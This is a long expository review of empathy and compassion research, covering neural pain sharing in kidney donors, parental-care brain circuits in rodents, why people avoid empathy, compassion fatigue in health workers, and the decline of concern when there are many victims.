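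### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

If sharing another's pain too closely makes people turn away from the sufferer, unusually helpful people should share it no more than others do, and perhaps less. Abigail Marsh's laboratory at Georgetown University tested people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year.

People who donate a kidney to a stranger are a good group in which to look for concern because they could easily avoid the distress. Most people avoid being upset by strangers with kidney failure by not thinking about them, so someone who only wanted to feel less distressed would have little reason to choose surgery.

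*Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self-Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Cardinale and Vekaria, 2018) compared 25 donors with 27 similar people who had not donated. Each participant watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on the thumbnail, and later went through the same thing. In the anterior insula, donors showed more overlap than non-donors between their responses to the stranger's pain and fear and their responses to their own.

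A region can be active in two situations for different reasons, so O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, applied pattern classifiers to the experiment, with 29 donors and 28 controls. They trained a classifier to tell a participant's own pain from no pain, tested whether it could tell when the stranger was in pain, and then did the same in reverse. This worked in several regions in both groups, unlike in the earlier comparison, where a classifier for felt pain failed on observed pain and vice versa. It worked better in donors than in controls in the right anterior insula, the cingulate cortex and an area that helps to plan movement. For the fear of coming pain, donors showed more similarity in the left anterior insula. The second paper refines the first but does not replicate it, because both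 draw on the same project.

The researchers then asked participants to watch the stranger again, this time watching closely and imagining how she felt. The groups no longer differed reliably for pain, though donors still showed more similarity for fear in the cingulate cortex. Donors may therefore differ less in their ability to share a stranger's pain than in their tendency to share it without being asked. But the instruction also told people to watch closely, so donors may simply have been paying more attention to the stranger from the beginning.

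Despite the group differences in the brain, the donors rated the stranger's pain, fear and discomfort about as highly as the controls did. The donors needed more pressure to report the same pain themselves, an average of 40 pounds per square inch against 26 for the controls, but the brain differences remained after O'Connell and colleagues adjusted for this.

The classifier detects what felt and observed pain have in common and ignores any brain activity that marks pain as someone else's, so donors with greater overlap might still be very clear about whose pain it is. The scans also don't show that sharing pain led anyone to donate, since every donor had already donated. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) found that 61 donors cared more about harm than 58 controls did, and more readily endorsed helping people impartially.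 Such convictions could lead someone to donate even without sharing others' pain to an unusual degree. Jarrett reports that the researchers acknowledged the results may not apply to less exceptional people.

### Strong sharing and unregulated sharing

The findings on donors are difficult to reconcile with the view that closely sharing pain is harmful in itself. The findings on schoolchildren also count against that view, because intense emotion went with more sympathy in children who could regulate it. Neither study settles the matter alone. Nobody measured how well the donors regulated their emotions or how distressed they felt in the scanner, and the children were assessed on how intensely they felt emotions in general, not on how much they shared anyone's pain.

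People helped less after placebo pain relief, which is another reason to doubt that sharing less of others' pain is better. However, pain in a laboratory is brief. A little more discomfort might prompt someone to help a person receiving a brief electric shock, but might make them leave a burns unit.

Stronger shared feeling may therefore increase helping until the observer can no longer manage it, and reduce helping beyond that point. The amount of feeling a person can manage would differ between people and change over a working day. Making a tired nurse feel less is one possible remedy, but it is risky if it also weakens the nurse's reason to go into the patient's room. Rest, a colleague's help or more warmth for the patient could keep the nurse at the bedside without making them feel less of the patient's pain.

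## Parental care and affiliation as the source of compassion

One hypothesis is that compassion reuses brain circuits that evolved for looking after offspring. Mammals cared for helpless young long before humans comforted strangers, so evolution may have extended an old system to new recipients. Sharing a person's pain explains why an observer feels bad, but an observer who feels bad has as much reason to leave as to stay. A system that evolved for infant care would explain why people approach someone who is crying, feel tender towards them, and can find it rewarding to stay even when it is sad.

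The evolutionary argument for compassion as a separate emotion showed only that a caring state would have been useful. The parental care hypothesis adds a mechanism, which researchers can damage or activate in animals to see whether their caregiving changes.

### From a pup's call to a mother's approach

Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice. A rodent mother smells and touches her pups and hears their ultrasonic distress calls. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that losing one of these senses has little effect on her care, but losing two or more severely disrupts it.

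Signals about the pups reach the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus. Female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they have no obvious trouble moving or perceiving. Electrical stimulation of the area can make virgin females and even males behave like mothers. Numan (2016), in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, argues that the region controls a mother's interest in her young rather than any particular movement. Ewes, which do not carry their lambs, also lose interest in them after damage to the core circuit. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* reports that marmosets, which are primates, carried and tolerated infants less after damage to one part of the area, while their other social behaviour remained normal.

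The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp called the wider network the Maternal Care System. In Numan's model, the preoptic area makes infants attractive by activating the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose neurons release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens normally inhibits the neighbouring ventral pallidum, but dopamine reduces this inhibition. The pallidum can then respond to signals about the infant from the amygdala, and its output draws the mother towards the infant. Numan suggests that early contact also strengthens the connection between the amygdala and the pallidum, which would explain why the attraction outlasts the hormones of late pregnancy.

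The preoptic area also suppresses avoidance. In most mammals, females that have never given birth avoid or reject infants. Jamieson and Kohl describe a circuit in mice that can change this. One group of preoptic neurons promotes care, another group in a nearby region promotes attacks on pups, and each inhibits the other. Reproductive state shifts the balance between them. The circuit therefore weakens a mother's urge to avoid the pup, so she doesn't have to overcome that urge by wanting the pup more.

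The dopamine part of the circuit behaves much like a reward signal. Rats press a lever to get access to pups, and can do so more often than for cocaine. In virgin female mice that were becoming used to pups, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area were most active during contact with the pups. When researchers briefly silenced these neurons during contact, the mice were later worse at retrieving pups.

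The circuit also produces unpleasant feelings. Pup distress calls activate neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, and the activity of these neurons tracks the negative feeling the calls produce. The same neurons are active while females retrieve pups, and first-time mothers with damage to the habenula retrieve them poorly. An aversive response to crying may therefore help motivate a mother to act. If human compassion inherited this arrangement, it should include some distress, which would fit the mixture of warmth and distress that Ashar's team found.

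### Approaching a pup and caring for it

Catherine Dulac's group identified some of the cells involved. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (2014), Wu, Autry and colleagues found preoptic neurons that produce the signalling molecule galanin and are active when mice of either sex care for pups. Destroying these neurons markedly impaired parental care. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. Jamieson and Kohl report that activating the neurons suppressed male aggression and made both sexes groom pups more.

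In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) used light to activate or inhibit specific connections from these neurons. They measured how much a mouse wanted to reach pups by how often it climbed over a barrier in its cage. Activating the connection to the ventral tegmental area made virgin mice of both sexes cross more often, and inhibiting it made virgin females cross less often. Activating the connection to the periaqueductal grey had no effect on crossing, but it increased grooming and suppressed males' attacks on pups.

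Virgin males with an active connection to the ventral tegmental area climbed over to the pups but still attacked them. Wanting to reach a pup is therefore distinct from treating it gently. Affiliative reward may explain why a compassionate person approaches someone who is suffering, but the person also needs a reason to be kind.

Kohl and colleagues also recorded from the neurons that connect to the ventral tegmental area while mice cared for pups without stimulation. They found no significant change in activity, though in 4 of 12 mice the neurons responded weakly as the animal entered the nest. The connection's normal role is therefore less clear than the effects of stimulating it.

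Stress can lead to neglect of the young. Neurons that release corticotropin-releasing hormone, a stress signal, connect to cells that promote neglect of pups and aggression towards them. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which virgin rats received the hormones of pregnancy and then corticotropin-releasing hormone in the brain. The rats retrieved and groomed pups less, and at higher doses they killed them. Previous experience with pups weakened the effect and prevented the killing. The experiments do not establish that the same circuit explains why an experienced nurse can stay with a distressing patient when a new colleague can't, though the two cases look similar.

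### Oxytocin and opioids

Oxytocin is a hormone that also carries signals within the brain. Its best-supported role in parenting is to start maternal care. Delivering it to the brain encourages maternal behaviour in rats and sheep, and blocking it delays the onset. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slower to begin caring for pups, but Jamieson and Kohl describe their deficits after that point as "surprisingly subtle". Oxytocin can also strengthen care that is already under way, partly by increasing dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, but established mothers can care for their young without it.

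The human evidence is more limited. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reviews experiments in which adults received oxytocin through the nose. The hormone changed how the amygdala and striatum responded to infants, increased adults' preference for infant faces, and made women more responsive to crying. These effects are causal, but preferring a baby's face is different from feeling concern for an adult with cancer. Other studies measure oxytocin in the blood, on the assumption that it rises and falls with oxytocin in the brain. Little oxytocin crosses between the two, so a high blood level does not by itself show that more is acting on the parenting circuit.

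Most of the animal evidence on parenting suggests that opioids inhibit parental care, although they seem a likely source of the pleasure of closeness because they relieve pain and can feel good. Morphine suppresses maternal behaviour in rats, and blocking opioid receptors increases nursing. After birth, the hypothalamus also produces fewer of the receptors that morphine acts on.

*Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* suggests, however, that a rise in opioids during birth may help a new mother accept her young, because opioids can inhibit a part of the amygdala involved in fear. Both findings could be right if opioids reduce fear during birth and restrain care afterwards. Neither gives much support to the idea that opioids produce the warmth in compassion. The human experiment with naltrexone doesn't test this idea because it did not measure warmth.

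### Mice that comfort adults

If compassion developed from parental care, interfering with the parenting circuit should affect how animals treat adults in distress. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a test of this idea by Weizhe Hong's laboratory. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced preoptic neurons that had been active around pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less. A pathway from the preoptic area to the dopamine system influenced both parenting and comforting, and both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

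This is the most direct evidence that care for young and care for adults share a mechanism, because changing the activity of cells that respond to pups also changed how mice treated adults. The overlap is only partial, though, since Kohl's team had found that galanin neurons barely responded when mice interacted with adults. Those adults may not have been distressed enough to activate the neurons, or a different set of preoptic neurons may respond to distressed adults.

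Mice have another route to similar behaviour. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers whose stress came to match that of a cagemate in pain groomed the cagemate and licked its injury. The hormone vasopressin excited amygdala neurons that drove both the matching and the care. These neurons acted on the ventral tegmental area, which made the care reinforcing. Sharing distress and finding care rewarding were parts of one process here, so the parental hypothesis may explain what happens after a feeling is shared, instead of replacing shared affect as an explanation.

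None of these experiments establishes that a mouse wants its companion to feel better. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that rodents might help to avoid being alarmed or to prepare for a threat. A mouse that grooms a frightened companion until it calms down has also removed something unpleasant from its own surroundings. Giving the mouse an easy way to leave, as Batson did with human observers, would help distinguish the two motives.

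### Preston's theory of rescue

The psychologist Stephanie Preston has proposed how care for offspring could become help for strangers. Her account starts with retrieval, in which an animal fetches a pup and brings it back to the nest. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* explains that virgin females and even males can come to approach newborns once they are used to them, and that the circuit behind retrieval can prompt animals to protect young that are not their own. Preston's Altruistic Response Model uses the same urge to explain why people run into burning buildings or jump into icy water to rescue others.

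Preston's model predicts that people will feel the strongest urge to help when a victim's situation resembles that of a stranded pup, meaning that the victim is helpless and distressed, the need is immediate, and the observer knows how to meet it. Preston also predicts that such a situation prepares the observer's body to move, whereas most theories of empathy predict only a feeling.

In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, Preston's group tested the predictions about helplessness and immediacy. They asked 117 students in a laboratory and 29 people in a scanner to read descriptions of charities and decide how much of their earnings to donate. One cause helped people whose boat had capsized. Depending on the version, the charity jumped in to save them, warmed them afterwards, made rescue harnesses or bought blankets.

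Participants gave 69% of their tokens to charities for babies and children and 56% to charities for adults. Immediacy had a much smaller effect, as going from the bottom to the top of a seven-point scale would add only about 3.4 percentage points. The preference for the young grew with immediacy when the help sounded nurturing, but not when it sounded heroic. That pattern disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much emotion each description evoked, or for how important the cause seemed. Helplessness and immediacy may increase giving by evoking emotion, or the charities for children may simply have been more moving.

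The scans gave some support to the prediction about movement. While reading, people who showed this pattern of giving more strongly had more activity in brain areas that prepare movement. Some of the same areas were active when they imagined pulling an object towards themselves. But readiness to move does not distinguish concern from distress. In an earlier experiment that Preston's group cites, people who tapped fastest while watching a video of a woman falling reported both more empathic concern and more personal distress in daily life. The charity experiment also did not test whether people feel a stronger urge to help when they have the necessary skill, since anyone can donate tokens.

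### Tenderness towards a baby and sympathy for an adult

A crying baby is both vulnerable and in immediate need, so it is hard to tell which an observer is responding to. Lishner and colleagues separated the two in experiments, linking tenderness to vulnerability and sympathy to current need. On this account, a sleeping baby evokes tenderness, while a strong adult with a broken leg evokes mainly sympathy.

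Parents have to stay interested in an infant that is safe and act quickly when it is not. Lishner and colleagues base their account on the idea that people can extend parental feelings to others, so tenderness and sympathy may both originate in care for the young. But tenderness alone would not explain compassion well, because many people who suffer look neither young nor fragile. Preston's retrieval theory better explains concern for them because it gives immediate need its own role.

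The parental system may also produce warmth that doesn't match how much help a person needs. *The Parental Care Motivational System and Why It Matters (for Everyone)* argues that superficial childlike cues can trigger the system in parents and non-parents alike. If so, a patient with a round, youthful face might receive more tenderness than an older patient in equal pain.

### Reward activity in mothers and helpers

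Brain imaging in human mothers is broadly consistent with the animal model. Numan summarises studies in which seeing infants' faces or hearing their cries increased activity in mothers' hypothalamus, ventral tegmental area, ventral pallidum and amygdala. Jamieson and Kohl add that the reward areas often respond more to a mother's own infant than to an unfamiliar one, and that this response correlates with measures of her attachment.

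Researchers have difficulty distinguishing the preoptic area from other parts of the hypothalamus with current scanners, so these studies can't confirm that it has the same central role in humans. The comparison between infants is also ambiguous because a mother's own baby is more familiar and important to her, which could increase activity even in areas that have little to do with care.

Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2015) looked for similar brain activity when people helped someone who was not an infant. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* reports that the link between people's concern scores and what they sacrificed to spare someone pain was associated with activity in the ventral tegmental area, the caudate (part of the striatum) and the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers interpret these areas as important for attachment and caregiving.

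But dopamine and the striatum are involved in many kinds of reward. Striatal activity also accompanies winning money, receiving praise and learning that something unpleasant won't happen. Relief is a serious alternative explanation in this experiment because participants had to watch any pain they failed to prevent, so someone who hated watching pain would also have found it rewarding to spare the other person. Sacrifice wasn't linked to scores on the personal distress scale, but given what that scale measures, this is only weak evidence against relief.

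Reward-related brain activity on another person's behalf does not by itself show care for a sufferer either. In several studies, the ventral striatum responded when people won money for friends or charities, although nobody in the task was suffering. *Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward* (Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, 2015), a meta-analysis, is among the studies that did not find this response. Changes in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex after compassion training are similarly ambiguous.

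Activity in the septal area, close to the ventral striatum, may not be a more specific marker of care. Preston's group examined a region that covers parts of both areas and had been identified in an earlier study comparing charitable donations with monetary rewards. Activity in this region did not follow the pattern of giving to vulnerable victims in immediate need, and neither did activity in the subgenual cortex. The group scanned only 29 people, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Even if septal activity predicted who would help, it would not show why they helped. The septum may also contribute to avoidance, since stimulating one pathway to the lateral septum makes mice recoil from pups.

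No human study is equivalent to the experiment in which silencing pup-responsive neurons made mice comfort adults less. A convincing test would change activity in the human parenting circuit, then measure concern for a suffering adult, and would include an easy way for participants to leave. Researchers would also need to check that the change had not simply made every reward more attractive or the sight of pain less upsetting. Oxytocin given through the nose is the closest available method, but it can't target the preoptic area alone, and the experiments with infants' faces and cries did not include an easy way to leave.

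## Why people avoid feeling for others

In the escape experiments, participants watched someone suffer before deciding whether to leave. In everyday life, people can often leave before they feel anything. For example, someone who notices a homeless man in a wheelchair a hundred feet ahead can cross the street before seeing his face.

In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), the psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people have motives for and against feeling what others feel, and that they can act on these motives without being aware of them. He uses this idea to explain why empathy varies a great deal even though it often looks automatic. People begin to copy another person's expression within a fraction of a second, yet their empathy can vanish when the sufferer supports a rival team. People avoid empathy because sharing suffering is painful, because helping may require them to give something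 up, or because sympathy for a competitor would make it harder to win. They seek it out to share someone's happiness, to feel close to others, or to appear to be a good person.

Zaki describes three ways in which people act on these motives:

- **Choosing situations.** In 1988 Mark Pancer set up an unattended charity table in a busy university walkway. Passers-by kept further away when it displayed a picture of a suffering child than when the child looked healthy.
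- **Shifting attention.** In 1995 Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone had people watch their romantic partner rate the attractiveness of others, then guess what the partner had been thinking. They guessed less accurately when the others were very attractive.
- **Reinterpreting the need.** In 1966 Lerner and Simmons had observers watch a person receive electric shocks. Those who expected to keep watching thought less of the victim than those who expected to stop.

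Pancer's study is the most convincing of the three because he measured what people did. Both versions of the table asked for money, so a wish to avoid being asked can't explain the difference. The study of couples is harder to interpret. Zaki infers that people turned their attention away from thoughts that might hurt them, but jealousy could have made them guess badly even if they paid close attention. The observers in the third study could not avoid seeing the shocks, and thinking less of the victim may have made watching easier to bear.

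People may also avoid someone who is suffering because they expect to feel concern. In 1994 Shaw, Batson and Todd let participants choose between two descriptions of a disadvantaged person. Participants avoided the more emotional one if they knew they would later have a chance to help. That description would have been just as upsetting if nobody had asked for help, so distress alone doesn't explain why they avoided it. They probably expected it to move them to give more than they wanted to.

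### Choosing whether to empathize

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, developed the empathy selection task to test whether people avoid empathy even when they would lose nothing by feeling it. Most versions have 40 trials. On each trial, participants choose between two decks of cards and then see a photograph of a person. If they choose the empathy deck, they try to feel what the person is feeling and write a sentence about it. If they choose the other deck, they stay detached and write a sentence about the person's age and gender. They can't submit the sentence for ten seconds, so choosing the easier deck doesn't let them finish sooner, and nobody asks them to help.

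In 11 studies with 1,204 online participants, people chose empathy on about 36% of trials on average, not counting the conditions in which the researchers had tried to remove the avoidance. With each further trial, the odds of choosing it fell by 2%, which adds up to a drop of a little over half across 40 trials. The researchers changed the two options from study to study to find out what people were avoiding:

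| First option | Second option | How often people chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Share a refugee child's feelings | Describe the child's age and gender | 33% and 26% |
| Share an angry stranger's emotion and name it in three words | Name the emotion in three words | 41% |
| Judge how a picture makes another person feel | Judge how it makes oneself feel | 30% and 34% |
| Share a refugee child's feelings for ten seconds | Share them for three seconds | 38% |

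The second comparison is the most informative, because participants had to write the same kind of answer either way. They still preferred not to share the emotion, but by a modest margin.

The wish to avoid distress doesn't fully explain these choices. In three of the studies, some photographs showed happy people, whose feelings should be pleasant to share. Participants chose empathy for them on 34% to 38% of trials, compared with 35% to 41% for angry or sad people.

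Cameron and colleagues propose that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. Participants rated the empathy deck as more effortful than the alternative, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated it as more unpleasant and felt less successful at it. Those who felt more successful at empathizing chose it more often (a correlation of .39). Those who found it more effortful or unpleasant chose it less often, but these correlations were weaker (−.23 each). However, participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so some may have justified avoiding empathy by calling it difficult.

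Two experiments changed how good participants thought they were at empathizing and at describing faces. During practice, the researchers falsely told one group that they were better than 95% of people at describing faces but only average at empathizing. This group then chose empathy on 22% of trials in one experiment and 33% in the other. A second group received the opposite feedback and chose empathy on 48% and 51% of trials.

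Confidence therefore affected the choice. But the feedback also lowered the second group's confidence in their ability to describe, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of believing one is good at empathy. Even people who believed they were excellent at empathizing and mediocre at describing did not come to prefer empathy, choosing each deck about half the time.

In the study with different durations, the shorter option saved seven seconds a trial, or nearly five minutes for someone who always chose it. Participants may have chosen it just to finish the survey sooner.

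### How far the results depend on the task

*To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of 296 Americans. Participants chose empathy on 34% of trials when the photographs showed one person, almost the same result as in the original study. The figure rose to 53% when the photographs showed several people, although participants still rated empathizing as slightly more effortful than describing. The 53% is best read as no clear preference, because it is barely above chance and the test statistic printed with it doesn't match the reported probability.

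Participants rated describing a group as harder than describing one person, but rated empathizing with either as about equally hard. They may have chosen empathy more often for groups because describing had become more tedious. If so, the percentage of empathy choices depends partly on how easy the describing task is, and doesn't measure how often people avoid empathy in general.

The preference may also depend on who takes part. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, gave the refugee-style version of the task to patients with brain damage and to healthy volunteers. Overall, participants chose empathy on 45% of trials, which was not reliably below half, and the 24 healthy volunteers chose it on 52%. In a second version, where people judged either their own reaction to a picture or somebody else's, participants overall chose empathy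 on 36% of trials. Participants' choices in the two versions were uncorrelated (r = .01), so the versions don't seem to measure one general willingness to empathize.

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) used the same two versions, and its 16 healthy volunteers chose empathy on 37% of trials in the first version, close to the original result. Averages from groups this small are imprecise, so the 52% is only weak evidence that some kinds of people don't avoid empathy.

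A deeper limitation is that participants see the photograph whichever deck they choose, so they can avoid the work of sharing a feeling but not the sight of the person. The task also requires them to produce a feeling on demand about a stranger whose situation they know nothing about. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a supplementary study they replaced the photographs with short descriptions of good and bad events in people's lives. Participants then chose empathy more often than detachment, and also felt more successful at it. People may thus avoid guessing at a stranger's feelings but not avoid strangers whose feelings they understand.

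### Whether people avoid compassion too

If people withdraw from suffering only because sharing it is distressing, they should have no reason to avoid compassion. Singer and Klimecki describe compassion as warm and rewarding, which implies that people would even choose it when they can.

Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2021), in *Caring is Costly*, tested this by adding a deck that asked participants to feel compassion for the person in the photograph. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports the results of the first two studies, in which one group chose between compassion and detachment and another between empathy and detachment:

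| | Chose compassion over detachment | Chose empathy over detachment |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 25% | 30% |
| Second study | 21% | 29% |

When participants chose between compassion and empathy, they chose empathy more often. When detachment was also an option, they tended to choose it. They rated compassion as more mentally taxing than empathy or detachment, and those who found it more taxing chose it less.

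These results are strong evidence against the claim that only distress makes people reluctant to feel for others. They also contradict the common view that compassion is the easier of the two. A person may find compassion pleasant to feel but hard to summon for a stranger, just as someone who enjoys running may put off going for a run.

But the experiments don't show that compassion makes people turn away from a sufferer, because participants who declined the compassion deck had to describe the same person instead. Batson predicts that leaving won't satisfy people who already feel concern, while Scheffer's team mostly asked whether people want to start feeling it. Both findings can be true, and the 1994 experiment by Shaw and colleagues suggests why. People who expect that feeling concern will commit them to helping have a reason to avoid feeling it.

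The final study came closer to Batson's situation by using more detailed and immersive pleas for help and letting participants escape. Participants told to feel compassion preferred to escape about as strongly as those told to remain detached. Something about the pleas themselves may have put people off, but if the instruction to feel compassion had given participants a strong reason to stay, they should have been less eager to escape than the detached group. The result offers little support for the idea that telling people to be compassionate will keep them with someone who is suffering, though the instruction may have failed to produce much compassion.

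### Compassion fatigue

People who work with patients can't easily avoid other people's suffering, because they see it on every shift. Since the 1990s, nurses and therapists have used the term "compassion fatigue" for the exhaustion and loss of sympathy that can follow. Burnout is a broader term for exhaustion and detachment caused by work, including work that involves little suffering.

The name "compassion fatigue" implies that caring wears people out. Klimecki and Singer have proposed calling the condition "empathic distress fatigue" instead. In their view, health workers become exhausted by repeatedly taking on patients' pain as their own. Compassion should then protect workers, since it directs their attention to the patient and adds a positive feeling.

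The usual questionnaires for compassion fatigue don't show what causes it. One of the most widely used, the Professional Quality of Life scale, divides compassion fatigue into burnout and secondary traumatic stress, with symptoms such as intrusive thoughts about what happened to a patient. It separately scores compassion satisfaction, the pleasure people take in helping. None of the three scores measures how much compassion someone feels for patients. A nurse could have a high fatigue score because of shared pain, an excessive workload, or frightening events on the ward.

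Researchers could give health workers Davis's concern and personal distress scales along with a burnout questionnaire. If Klimecki and Singer's proposal is right, burnout will rise with distress but not with concern. But distress and burnout would also be correlated if exhausted people found it harder to stay calm. This is likely because the items on Davis's personal distress scale are mostly about losing control in emergencies. A negative correlation between concern and burnout could mean that concern protects people or that burnout reduces concern.

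Working conditions could produce the same pattern. If workload correlates .5 with distress and .5 with burnout, distress and burnout will correlate at .25 even if neither affects the other. A meta-analysis of many such surveys would estimate the correlation more precisely, but its cause would still be unclear.

A longitudinal study is more useful because it can establish whether distress or exhaustion came first. Researchers would measure distress, concern and exhaustion when nurses start work, then check whether early distress predicts later exhaustion among nurses who began equally tired and had similar workloads. A nurse's home life or health could still affect both, so the strongest test would be an experiment that reduced distress, or increased compassion, and tracked burnout for months. The experiments that led Klimecki and Singer to distinguish empathic distress from compassion measured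 how people felt while watching films of suffering, rather than burnout after years on a ward.

Studies of doctors are consistent with the idea that people learn to protect themselves. Zaki cites research showing that doctors and nurses underestimated their patients' pain. In another study, doctors' brain responses to pictures of people being pricked with needles were weaker than other people's within about a tenth of a second of the picture appearing. Zaki interprets this as doctors regulating their empathy so they can do work such as cutting into a patient. But doctors also know from experience that a needle does little harm, and people who find needles upsetting may be less likely to study medicine. The weaker response therefore doesn't establish that the doctors were avoiding anything, or that they cared less.

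Some evidence suggests that tiredness reduces concern. In a 2003 study by Nelson, Klein and Irvin, mentally exhausted observers were more likely to judge a suffering person's emotions inappropriate, and they felt less concern as a result. This fits Goetz and colleagues' prediction that overloaded people will feel less compassion. It also suggests that some nurses who seem worn out by compassion may instead feel less compassion because they are tired. If so, shorter shifts might help them more than training them to feel differently.

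Merely expecting to be exhausted may have a similar effect. Cameron, Harris and Payne found that people who expected empathizing with a sufferer to be emotionally exhausting were more inclined to deny that the sufferer had a complex inner life. If health workers do the same, they could start to seem cold before they are worn out.

### What makes people less likely to turn away

People are more willing to feel for those they know. In Scheffer and colleagues' compassion experiments, participants avoided compassion less for people close to them than for distant acquaintances, and they found it less taxing. Familiarity may make compassion easier, but people also have more reason to make the effort for a friend. *Empathy at the Gates* similarly attributes people's greater willingness to empathize with relatives to stronger incentives. A nurse who learns something about a patient's life might find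 compassion a little easier and have a little more reason to make the effort.

Small rewards may be enough to get people to empathize. Cameron and colleagues asked participants to choose between an empathy trial for $2 and a detached trial for varying lower amounts. On average, participants were indifferent when the detached trial paid $1.61, so they valued avoiding empathy at 39 cents. The payments were hypothetical, but the result suggests that many people have only a mild aversion to this kind of empathy.

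The way people make themselves feel less bad about others' suffering can also affect how much they help. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoianova and Marsh (2017) showed people images of others in distress and asked them either to think hopefully about what they saw or to distance themselves from it. Both strategies reduced negative feelings, but only hopeful thinking increased positive ones. In a sample from the general community, people donated more to charity after thinking hopefully than after distancing themselves. This comparison doesn't show whether hope increased donations, distance reduced them, or both.

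Confidence is the most promising of these influences because experiments have changed it directly. But the false feedback was about participants' ability to empathize, not their ability to relieve suffering, and they had no opportunity to help anyone. Cameron's team suggest that people might choose empathy more often if they thought it would be useful for helping, but their task didn't test this.

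A 1977 experiment by Dale Miller gives some indirect support. Miller described a family in need to people who differed in how strongly they believed that the world is just. Those with a strong belief helped less when told that the family's suffering would persist than when told that it was temporary. If help can't end the suffering, such people may be able to feel that things are fair only by deciding that the family deserves its misfortune. If so, giving a nurse an achievable task, such as making a dying patient comfortable for the night, could help.

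## Why concern weakens when there are many victims

Many psychologists think people care less when they face far more suffering than they could relieve, as when they see news of a famine or a war. Researchers call this compassion fade or the collapse of compassion. A related finding, the identifiable victim effect, is that people are more willing to help a particular person than anonymous people. An appeal for one named child differs from an appeal for starving millions in both the number of victims and whether they are identified, so experimenters have to vary the two separately.

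### Rising too slowly, staying flat or falling

Researchers use "compassion fade" for several different patterns. The numbers in this table are invented amounts of concern or money, and the first row shows what would happen if every victim counted equally.

| Response | 1 victim | 2 victims | 8 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Rises too slowly | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Stays flat | 10 | 10 | 10 |
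| Falls | 10 | 9 | 7 |

In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues proposed that each additional life at risk adds less feeling than the one before, so total feeling rises too slowly. In 2004 Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people who saw photographs of four pandas did not give reliably more than people who saw one. In the best-known experiments on children in need, people gave less when there were more children.

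As the number of victims grows, the total amount people give may rise more slowly than the number of victims, stay the same, or fall. The amount per victim shrinks in all three cases, but people give less for eight victims than for one only if the total falls. Someone with little money might reasonably give the same amount however many people need help. Giving less because more people need help is much harder to justify.

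### One child or several

In *The identified victim effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov varied both the number of victims and whether they were identified. They asked people to contribute to a life-saving treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed. Some participants also learned the children's names and ages and saw their photographs. Identifying a single child increased what people would give, but identifying the members of the group made essentially no difference. When the researchers collected real money, single children received far more than a group that included some of the same children.

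Participants also reported the most distress over a single identified child. In one of the studies, with just over 100 students, ratings of concern did not reliably correlate with willingness to give. The feeling that was strongest for a single child was therefore closer to empathic distress than to compassion.

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that donations could begin to fall with the second child. They told 208 Swedish students about a hungry seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would donate. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. Another 168 students could donate money they had just earned, and gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. This second result is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction,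 about one time in ten.

The students also felt better about donating to one child than to two. In a further experiment with 107 students, the muscles that produce a smile were more active when the students looked at one child. Västfjäll and colleagues interpret this as compassion, but people might also smile at the prospect of feeling generous.

Identifying a victim can increase donations even when donors learn nothing about the person. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people gave more simply because the victim had already been chosen. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported a larger contrast. An appeal with a photograph of a girl named Rokia raised considerably more than statistics about people in need.

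### What larger studies found

The appeals in the Rokia experiment differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the appeal about Rokia told a story and explained how a gift would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points with no picture, and it covered adults as well as children.

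Hart and his co-authors removed these differences in two experiments with 924 and 1,085 Americans. In the first, participants read about one named woman in poverty, five named women, millions of women, or one woman alongside the statistics. The second compared one identified person with statistics about many people and varied the pictures separately. In both experiments, the researchers found no significant difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many.

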